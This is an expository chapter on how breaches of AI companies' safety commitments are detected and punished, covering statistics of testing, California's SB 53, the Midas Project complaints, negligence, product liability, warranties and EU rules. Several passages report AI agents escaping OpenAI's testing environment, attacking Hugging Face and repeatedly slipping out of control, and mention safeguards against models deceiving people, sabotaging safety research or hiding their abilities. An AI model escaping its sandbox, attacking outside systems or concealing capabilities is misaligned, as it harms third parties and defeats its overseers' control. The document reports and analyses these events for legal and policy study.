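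## How a breach of a safety commitment is detected and punished

The burden of proof matters only once somebody suspects a breach and can act on the suspicion. The wording of a company's commitment largely determines how hard a breach is to find.

### What an outsider has to observe

The table returns to the five wordings of a promise about dangerous answers from a chat model.

| Wording | What shows a breach | When an outsider could show it |
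|---|---|---|
| "A dangerous answer will not get through" | One dangerous answer | As soon as a user gets one |
| "We will ensure that no dangerous answer gets through" | One dangerous answer, or a lack of effort if a court reads the promise that way | At once, or after seeing the company's records |
| "We will take reasonable care" | Careless conduct | When a whistleblower, regulator or court brings out the records |
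| "Fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeed" | Too many successes in a fair set of attempts | After thousands of attempts, or fewer if the true rate is far too high |
| "We are 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 succeed" | Proof that the company lacked this confidence or good grounds for it | When its test results and internal estimates come out |

Five dangerous answers in 1,000 attempts are strong evidence against the stated rate only if they come from a single tester who decided beforehand to make 1,000 attempts. If 200 groups each make 1,000 attempts on a model that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000, there is about a 52% chance that at least one group gets five or more dangerous answers. That group is also the most likely to publish, so a fair accuser has to count the other groups' attempts too.

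A company can make a model look safer by publishing only the test batches with no failures. If a model fails 3 times in 1,000 on average, a batch of 1,000 tests has a 5% chance of finding no failures. A company that runs 20 batches has about a 64% chance of getting at least one clean batch to publish. An auditor can guard against this by asking for the results of every test the company ran.

Sometimes a company doesn't notice that something has gone wrong. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from OpenAI's testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it, days later.

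### Catastrophes too rare to count

Suppose a company estimates the risk that its model causes a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year, but the true risk is 1 in 100. Ten years would still pass without a catastrophe about 90% of the time, so a decade without one is very weak evidence that the company was right. Outsiders would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to support the company's figure with 95% confidence.

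A catastrophe would be much better evidence, because it is 100 times as likely in any given year if the true risk is 1 in 100 as it is if the company's figure is right. Someone who had been 99% sure of the company's figure, and thought the only alternative was 1 in 100, would then consider the two about equally likely. The company could still argue that it had been unlucky, and any punishment would come too late to help the victims.

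Regulators therefore have to look at how the company reached its estimate. They can check whether it used the method it promised, whether its test results support the number, and whether its staff believed the number. For example, a company might publish an estimate that assumes safeguards fail against 1% of attackers when an internal test found 5%. If the other inputs are right, the company has understated the risk fivefold, and a regulator could prove this by comparing the estimate with the test report before anyone was harmed.

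### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

A breach is harder to detect when a company describes a risk in words rather than numbers, because people first have to agree on what the words mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, tries to prevent this problem with a fixed scale, in which "unlikely" means a probability of no more than 33% and "very unlikely" means no more than 10%.

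The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understood these terms as the IPCC intended. In experiments published in 2009, they asked people to assign probabilities to sentences from IPCC reports. The readers' estimates were generally too close to 50%, even when the readers could look at the scale. A 2014 study in 24 countries found the same tendency. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself gave the range next to the word.

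AI companies could easily copy the IPCC's practice of assigning probability ranges to phrases like "very unlikely". This would stop them from choosing whichever meaning suited them after an accident. But the IPCC's scale is too coarse for the worst AI risks. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", extends up to 1%, which is 100 times a tolerance of 1 in 10,000.

### What company frameworks let outsiders check

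The most detailed study of the wording of AI safety policies is by the research organisation SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) scored twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, so companies could promise much more without inventing anything new.

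All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and none gave both a probability and a severity. None scored above 10% for setting numerical limits on how often their safeguards against misuse could fail. Most qualified their promises to pause with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate".

Two companies rewrote their frameworks during the study. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration, but its September 2025 version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length why it removed its promise to pause.

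The study has several limits, most of which it acknowledges. It scores companies on their written frameworks without checking what they do, so a careful company that writes little scores low, and one that breaks detailed promises can score high. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. Companies also get credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch anything.

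The scores depend on judgment and on the choice of criteria. SaferAI and another rating project, AI Lab Watch, both gave Google DeepMind 20%, but SaferAI gave Meta 21% and AI Lab Watch gave it 5%. SaferAI's benchmark comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study also contains small inconsistencies, such as giving OpenAI's governance score as 35% in one place and 39% in another. These are good reasons not to rely on the exact rankings, but they matter less for the findings about wording, because the study quotes the passages and readers can judge them.

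### Fines for breaking a framework

Only California's Attorney General can sue for fines under SB 53, so a watchdog group can complain that a company broke its own framework but cannot sue for the penalty itself. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have to publish a framework. As Stelling and colleagues note, what legally counts as a violation is also unclear.

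California officials get some information that the public does not. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a risk assessment every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Officials could compare these assessments with what the companies tell the public.

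KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 requires companies to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the requirement excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents escaped. SB 53 therefore did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting the law into practice, Ziosi (2026) argues that California should make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The report describes SB 53 as letting companies design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to verify it, which can't work as intended if those bodies never hear of the incidents.

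### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

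OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had said the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the critics. But when a law imposes a penalty, courts often give the defendant the benefit of the doubt. It is hard to predict which approach a California judge would take to a company policy that a statute makes binding.

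Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, it still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure this, and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI handled uncertainty about the model's cybersecurity and autonomy risks differently. In the model's safety report, OpenAI states that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model was High risk for cybersecurity, but treated it as High anyway. It also lacked definitive evidence on autonomy, but concluded that the extra safeguards were unnecessary. Both decisions may be reasonable if the autonomy tests were more reassuring. But a written rule for treating unclear results, like the one in version 2.2 of Anthropic's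 policy, would have left less room for dispute.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No fine or ruling over the release appears to have become public since.

The Midas Project made a simpler accusation in September. OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with SB 53. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to give the model a tier from one to three for each risk. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the safety reports for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

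OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control. Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing by reading the three reports, without testing a model or obtaining internal records. The maximum fine would be $3 million if a court agreed that each release was one violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier separately.

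### Suing over misleading safety claims

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, but failed to follow its own policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

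*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's response that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This may be a fair complaint about whom Attorney General Bonta chose to sue, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards.

The Unfair Competition Law can apply to statements in blog posts and advertisements as well as in frameworks. Courts applying it ask whether a statement is likely to deceive the public, and the state does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. An honest but misleading assurance could therefore violate this law even if it qualified for SB 53's exemption for good-faith statements.

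The state still needs evidence. California Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, filed seven weeks later, OpenAI had handed over little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June, alleging that the company launched ChatGPT deceptively and disregarded safety warnings (summarised in Faegre Drinker, 2026).

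In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Californian law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". The groups treat this estimate as an admission that the companies know how dangerous their work is, rather than accusing the chief executive of lying. If this argument succeeds, executives will have a reason to stop giving such estimates.

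By contrast, securities law encourages companies that sell shares to the public to disclose risks, because they can be liable for hiding them from investors. The groups' complaint also cites a share registration document from November in which Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the entire insurance industry can cover.

In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered a pharmacy company that had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion, for example that it never consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, a company that tells investors it is "95% confident" in its safeguards could be liable if it had hardly tested them, even if no attack ever succeeded.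 Courts are much less likely to penalise a claim such as "safety is our highest priority", which they tend to regard as ordinary sales talk.

### What auditors look at

Outside audits can find breaches that no user or victim would notice. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that without such audits, AI companies themselves define safety, decide whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results.

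G42 promises yearly external audits of its compliance. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised a review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer, like an auditor under the Illinois law, would notice if a test was late but not if it was badly designed.

Reviews of procedure work well for promises to act. Two auditors will usually agree on whether a company met a deadline, and neither needs to know more about testing models than the company does. When a company instead claims to be confident that a risk is low, someone has to judge whether the evidence justifies that confidence, which a review of procedure doesn't do.

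An auditor's findings also have to reach people who can act on them. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had committed to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

The fines in SB 53 may lead companies to promise less, and some evidence is consistent with this. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and Stelling and colleagues found it less comprehensive than the company's main safety policy. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies outside the five leading developers scored highest on 24 of the 65 criteria. One explanation they offer is that companies with less advanced models face less pressure to carry out what they write,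 which makes ambitious promises easier to make.

But xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks before SB 53 became law, though they may have seen regulation coming. Anthropic gave other reasons for dropping its promise to pause, mainly competition. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such promises. A pause could cost any of them far more than a $1 million fine, so the cost of keeping the promise probably explains these changes better than the penalty for breaking it.

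OpenAI's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the claim. The framework it wrote for regulators covers loss of control, which its voluntary framework does not. In August 2026, it called on California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had lobbied against the year before. Fortune (2026) cites an expert who thought tougher rules might also help OpenAI by holding back its competitors. Even if that was the motive, the company was willing to accept more enforceable duties as long as its rivals had them too.

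Enforcement is therefore most likely to lead lawyers to change "will" to "may" in safety commitments where the law allows it. Legislators can limit this by specifying what a framework must contain.

### Scored forecasts and fixed triggers

Companies could make statements of confidence easier to check by forecasting events that will soon be settled. A company might give a 10% chance that outside testers will get past its weapons filter by June. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a company believes the probability is q but states p, the score it should expect is

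q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest when p equals q. A company that believes the chance is 40% can expect a score of 0.24 if it says so, and 0.33 if it says 10%.

One forecast proves little, but a long record would show whether a company tends to understate its risks. Outsiders should choose the questions, since a company could otherwise pick easy ones. The company should also have no power to keep the testers out. The main weakness is that nobody can score forecasts of catastrophes in this way. A company that predicts filter failures well may still be badly wrong about mass deaths.

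A fixed trigger commits a company to a specific act if a measurable result occurs. For example, the company might promise to withdraw its model within seven days if more than five of 1,000 test attempts, chosen by an outside evaluator, get a dangerous answer. If the attempts are independent, a model that fails 1 time in 1,000 would set off this trigger in only about 1 in 1,700 runs of the test, while a model that fails 1 time in 100 would set it off about 93% of the time. The company could therefore measure risk as a probability and still make a promise that outsiders can check.

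Fixed tests go out of date, as Anthropic found, and developers can train a model to pass them. To keep its tests current, a company could allow itself to tighten a trigger at any time but loosen it only after 90 days' public notice. It could then correct a bad test, but couldn't loosen the trigger a week before release because a model was about to fail.

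## Who is liable after harm, and how the wording matters

Fines for breaking a safety policy go to the government, so injured people have to sue for compensation. American law gives them three main grounds: negligence, strict product liability and breach of warranty. The wording of a safety claim can decide a warranty case, but it matters much less in a product liability case.

Suppose a man disguises his request to get a nerve agent recipe from the chat model, then releases the agent in a railway station. He has no money, so the survivors sue the company.

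### Negligence and the company's own numbers

The survivors would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injuries. The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge breaks away, the loss L if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

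B < P × L.

Hand put no figures into the formula. He held only that it was fair to expect an attendant on board during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour. Juries rarely do the arithmetic either. But if an AI company has estimated its own risk, the survivors' lawyers have the figures they need to do it.

Suppose the company considered a second filter before release but left it out. The filter would have cost $2 million a year and stopped 60% of attacks, and an attack would cause $500 million of damage on average. Whether the company was careless depends on how likely an attack was.

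| Company's estimate of the chance of an attack each year | Expected yearly loss the filter would prevent | Careless to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3 million | Yes |
| 0.3% | $0.9 million | No |
| 95% confident that it is 0.3%, but 10% if wrong | About $2.4 million | Yes |

The last estimate differs from the one above it only because the company admitted some doubt. Allowing for that doubt more than doubles the expected loss, which makes the filter worth buying. A company that writes down only its best estimate therefore looks more careful than one that also records how wrong it might be. In principle, a company gains nothing by making no estimate at all, because the court asks what a reasonable company would have foreseen. But without an estimate, the survivors would have to pay an expert to produce the figures, and the company's lawyers could dispute every one.

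The company might reply that its competitors used no second filter either. Hand had already rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Prudent masters who heard the evening forecast would have taken shelter, but the tugs' radios did not work. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, and the others relied on whatever sets their crews brought. Hand still held the tugs liable, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A working radio was cheap, and some tug operators had already seen the need for one.

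By the same reasoning, a court could find every leading AI developer careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force in the United States, since a court may use them as evidence of what is reasonable. If a company ignores a respected standard, its opponents can use that against it. Following the standard gives the company a good argument but not a complete defence, because American courts do not treat even formal industry standards as decisive.

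Causation would be harder for the survivors to prove. The company would say that the attacker caused their injuries and could have found the recipe elsewhere. Someone else's crime is a weaker excuse if the company could foresee it, and a company whose safety policy lists chemical weapons among the main risks would find it difficult to say it couldn't. Kierans and colleagues point to nuclear power, where operators remain liable for harm by third parties if they did not take adequate security measures. They think AI companies should bear similar responsibility for misuse. The company could still succeed in arguing that the recipe was available elsewhere, especially if it had carefully measured its model's marginal risk and could use the results as evidence.

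### Strict liability and the chatbot cases

Under strict product liability, a company pays for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Once a victim shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

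Confidence language helps little here, because the court examines the product and not the company's state of mind. If the model's safeguards were defective, the company's honest 95% confidence in them does not matter. A published failure rate might lower customers' expectations or serve as a warning, but people in a railway station have not read it or agreed to the risk. A flat promise that no dangerous answer will get through could raise expectations and so worsen the company's position. Still, one dangerous answer would not prove a defect, because manufacturers do not have to sell the safest product possible.

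The survivors would also have to persuade the court that a chat model is a product, since strict liability does not normally cover services or ideas. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of a lawsuit against Character Technologies to go ahead. A mother had sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, following months of talking to the company's chatbots. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbots expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows that such a claim can survive a motion to dismiss.

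A lawsuit against OpenAI depends partly on a change from absolute to softer wording. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued that August. They later alleged that OpenAI had once required its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, but by February 2025 had loosened the rule to "take care in risky situations". OpenAI denies that it caused the death and argues that Raine broke its terms of use. If the parents prove their allegation about the rule change, the old rule would help them show that OpenAI knew of the danger and had a stricter design available. OpenAI could reply that refusing to talk to someone in distress also has dangers.

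### When a safety claim becomes a warranty

An express warranty is a seller's promise or statement of fact about a product that forms part of the bargain. If the warranty is untrue, the seller is liable even if they were careful. *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), a California Supreme Court case, involved a golf training device with a ball on an elastic cord. Its packaging said "Completely safe ball will not hit player", but the ball hit a 13-year-old boy on the head and injured his brain. The jury found for the sellers, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and the Supreme Court agreed with him. The sellers had argued that the words applied only if the player hit the ball properly, but the court read them as a promise to beginners too, since they were the most likely buyers.

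Under American sales law, a seller can create a warranty without using the word "guarantee", but a mere opinion does not create one. Of the five wordings for the chat model, "A dangerous answer will not get through" is the closest to the golf case. "We will ensure" would probably have the same effect in an advertisement. "Fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeed" is also a statement of fact, and the company would break it if the true rate were 1 in 100, however carefully it had tested. "We will take reasonable care" promises only how the company will act.

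"We are 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeed" is legally much safer for the company. At most, the company warrants that it held this confidence and had evidence to justify it. "We believe our model is safe" commits it to even less. A lawyer worried about warranties would therefore replace a stated rate with a statement of confidence, which is more honest about the evidence and harder to sue over.

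Warranty law would probably not help the people in the station, who bought nothing from the company. It also applies mainly to sales of goods, and a company that runs its model on its own servers can argue that it sells a service. The company's terms of use will usually disclaim warranties, although a seller cannot easily promise a specific fact and disclaim it in the same contract. A warranty claim is most useful to a business customer, such as a school that chose the model because of its advertised failure rate.

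### The Pinto and its two documents

A written estimate of risk can prove that a company thought carefully about safety, or that it knew about a danger and did nothing. The Ford Pinto case is the most famous example, but people often cite the wrong document.

Justice Tamura's opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) describes how a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway in May 1972. Another car hit it from behind at about 28 to 37 miles per hour, and the Pinto burst into flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture at 21 miles per hour. Design changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

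The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's losses to punish the defendant. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million. Gray's family won compensation on strict liability alone, without having to prove Ford was careless. For the punitive award, Grimshaw had to show "conscious disregard" of the probability of injury, so what Ford's managers knew was crucial.

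A report to a product review meeting in April 1971 helped to prove it. The report recommended delaying protective "flak suits" or bladders for the fuel tanks of all Ford cars from 1974 to 1976, which would save $20.9 million. The protection would have cost $4 to $8 per car. The appeals court thought a jury could infer from this that managers had delayed a known remedy to save money. The court was reviewing the evidence in the light most favourable to the verdict, as appeals courts do. Ford disputed how Grimshaw's lawyer had used the report.

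A different, more famous Ford memo compares 180 burn deaths, valued at $200,000 each, with the cost of a safety improvement at $11 per vehicle. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford waited eight years to improve the car because its cost-benefit analysis "said it wasn't profitable" to act sooner. But the magazine's reproduction of the table, *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977), shows that the analysis was about leaks in a rollover test. It covered 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, far more than Ford's Pintos, and put the benefits at $49.5 million and the costs at $137 million.

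The law professor Gary Schwartz later investigated the memo and found, according to WardsAuto, that it covered American vehicles in general and dealt with rollovers, not rear-end crashes. Ford had written it for federal regulators, who themselves put a value on human life. It did not discuss whether paying victims would be cheaper than a redesign, so it was not a decision to accept deaths from Pinto fires. The case against Ford in court did not depend on the memo, since the crash tests and the 1971 report were better evidence of what Ford knew about its own cars.

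Ford also tried to introduce accident statistics from Washington State to show that Pintos were no more likely than other cars to cause injury or death by fire. The trial judge excluded the statistics, and the appeals court agreed. The sample contained few Pinto fires, the field reports were unreliable, and Ford had modified the car during the period the data covered. An AI company that cited a low overall rate of harm in its defense could face the same objections, especially if it had updated its model several times.

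### Whether lawsuits discourage companies from estimating risk

Under negligence law, companies should weigh risks against costs, so it would be odd to punish them for doing so. In *Corporate risk analysis*, Viscusi tested whether jurors punish them anyway. He gave almost 500 jury-eligible people a case about a car accident. Some read that the company had done a sound risk analysis, of the kind regulators use, and decided against a safety improvement. The analysis did not make punitive damages less likely. Companies that placed a higher value on human life in their calculations, and so took safety more seriously, faced larger awards.

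Viscusi also describes two real verdicts. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors (GM), partly because the company had compared the risk of burns with the cost of design changes. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler over a door latch that would have cost 50 cents per vehicle to replace, plus $100,000 for tooling. Viscusi suggests that jurors compare the 50 cents with one dead child instead of with the small chance of a death in each vehicle. A judge later cut the GM award to about $1.1 billion, and an appeals court overturned the punitive award against Chrysler, so the original awards were larger than what the companies eventually paid.

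A follow-up study in Viscusi's *Punitive Damages* (2002) found that awards varied with how lawyers presented the analysis, but that mock jurors would not or could not follow instructions designed to produce efficient awards. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thought the original result should surprise nobody after the Pinto controversy, which he described as being about Ford's refusal to make an $11 alteration to each Pinto. His use of that figure, which comes from the rollover memo, suggests how hard it is for a company to correct the record once such a document is public.

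The evidence that companies respond by avoiding analysis is weaker. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, argues that hostile courts explain why GM did not think systematically about product safety before its 2014 recall of cars with faulty ignition switches. NHTSA (2014), the American road safety regulator, criticised GM training materials that discouraged employees from using words such as "defect" and "dangerous". Associated Press' *GM recall investigation reveals banned words* counted 68 words to avoid and quoted the explanation that "defect" could be "regarded as a legal admission". But a company can ban a word and still measure the danger, so the list does not prove that lawsuits led GM to analyse less.

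Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about keeping records. They cite research on nuclear power, based partly on interviews with judges, attorneys and insurers, which found that thorough documentation of governance can significantly reduce a company's liability. Both views may be right. A record of the precautions a company took will usually help it, but a record showing that it worked out the cost of a precaution and then rejected it may be the most damaging document in the case. One reason AI safety policies contain so few probabilities could be that companies fear creating such documents. Another is the lack of reliable estimates, and readers cannot tell from the policies' wording which reason matters more.

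Viscusi proposes that courts protect companies that analyze risks properly, and that companies in return place a much higher value on life. He cites a figure of about $9 million per life, which economists derive from the extra pay or lower prices people accept for small risks. That figure would have changed the result of the Ford memo, because the rollover improvement would have been worth its cost at about $690,000 per death, or less than $4 million in 2015 dollars.

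California has since made punitive damages harder to win. The court in *Grimshaw* refused to require "clear and convincing" evidence of malice, but Advocate Magazine's *Punitive damages* explains that state law now requires it. An AI company that considered a filter, estimated its benefit honestly and reasonably decided against it would have a good argument that the evidence did not meet this standard.

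### Approval as a shield

A regulator's approval can block lawsuits altogether, depending on what the regulator examined. The US Supreme Court made this distinction in two cases about Medtronic devices.

Federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that differ from federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court still allowed a woman to sue after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The pacemaker had reached the market through 510(k) clearance, for which the FDA had checked mainly that it was equivalent to an older device and had not required any particular design. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's artery. The FDA had given the catheter full premarket approval, which took about 1,200 hours on average, compared with 20 for clearance. The Court held that a jury could not decide that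 the approved catheter should have been safer, because this would add a state requirement to the federal one. Patients could still sue if the manufacturer had broken the FDA's own requirements.

An approval or audit gives AI developers a shield like this only if a statute creates one. If Congress attached such a shield to the audits that Illinois requires, it would protect companies based on a review closer to clearance than to approval, since the auditor mainly checks that a company follows its own framework. The survivors of the station attack could then lose their claim even though nobody had decided that the model was safe enough.

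A shield based on a thorough government review would be easier to defend, but survivors' ability to sue would then depend on the wording of the approval. Suppose the regulator approved the chat model on condition that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeed. Survivors could sue if the company had hidden tests showing a rate of 1 in 100. If the condition required only "appropriate safeguards", they would have almost no specific violation to prove. The company would also have less reason to add a better filter invented after the approval, because nobody could sue it for leaving it out.

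### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. Several bills in 2025 and 2026 proposed safe harbours for AI developers. An early version of California's Senate Bill 813, from 2025, would have let a developer defend itself in an injury case by showing that a private body had certified its model. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish specified technical information. Illinois's SB 3444, from 2026, proposed to shield frontier developers from liability for the most serious harms if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

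Kierans and colleagues propose tying certification to a cap on liability. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the American nuclear industry pays for an accident to the maximum insurance available. Victims get some compensation quickly, and operators know the most they could owe. But Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the damage can exceed the cap. Victims or taxpayers bear the remaining losses, which for AI could be enormous.

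Supporters of safe harbours argue that developers will test and document more if doing so protects them. A clear standard also helps small companies, which cannot bear the loss if they guess wrong about what a jury will think reasonable. Critics answer that a safe harbour removes the incentive to do better than the standard requires. *The T.J. Hooper* allows a court to find that a whole industry was too slow to adopt a precaution, but a safe harbour written around that industry's usual practice would prevent such a finding.

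A liability shield's conditions matter more than its label. A developer can publish a report about a dangerous model, so a shield that depends on publication gives developers a great deal of protection while adding very little safety. Viscusi's narrower idea of protecting the act of analysing risk seems better suited to the problem he identified. A court could stop lawyers from presenting a risk estimate as sufficient proof of malice and still hold the company liable if the estimate showed that it should have added the filter.

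### The new European rules

The European Union has made it easier to sue over software. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive covers software, including AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Liability is strict, and a company cannot exclude it by contract.

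An injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the Directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, if the person presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A claimant can also rely on a presumption if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and they show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

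For the station attack, disclosure might matter most. The survivors could ask for the company's red-teaming results and its estimate of how often the safeguards fail. If the company refused, the court might presume that its model was defective, so withholding a bad estimate would help the company less than in a system where claimants must find the evidence themselves. The company also could not reduce its liability merely because a criminal contributed to the harm.

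Confidence language offers little protection against product liability claims. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the company's advertising is relevant to what they may expect. The main defence for an unknown danger is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This standard is objective, so a company that sincerely believed its model was safe would still lose if a better test could have revealed the defect, unless it had another defence.

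The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not, for example, wages lost when a faulty recruitment tool rejects someone's application. The applicant must rely on national law and may have to prove, without the help the proposed directive would have given, that the company was careless.
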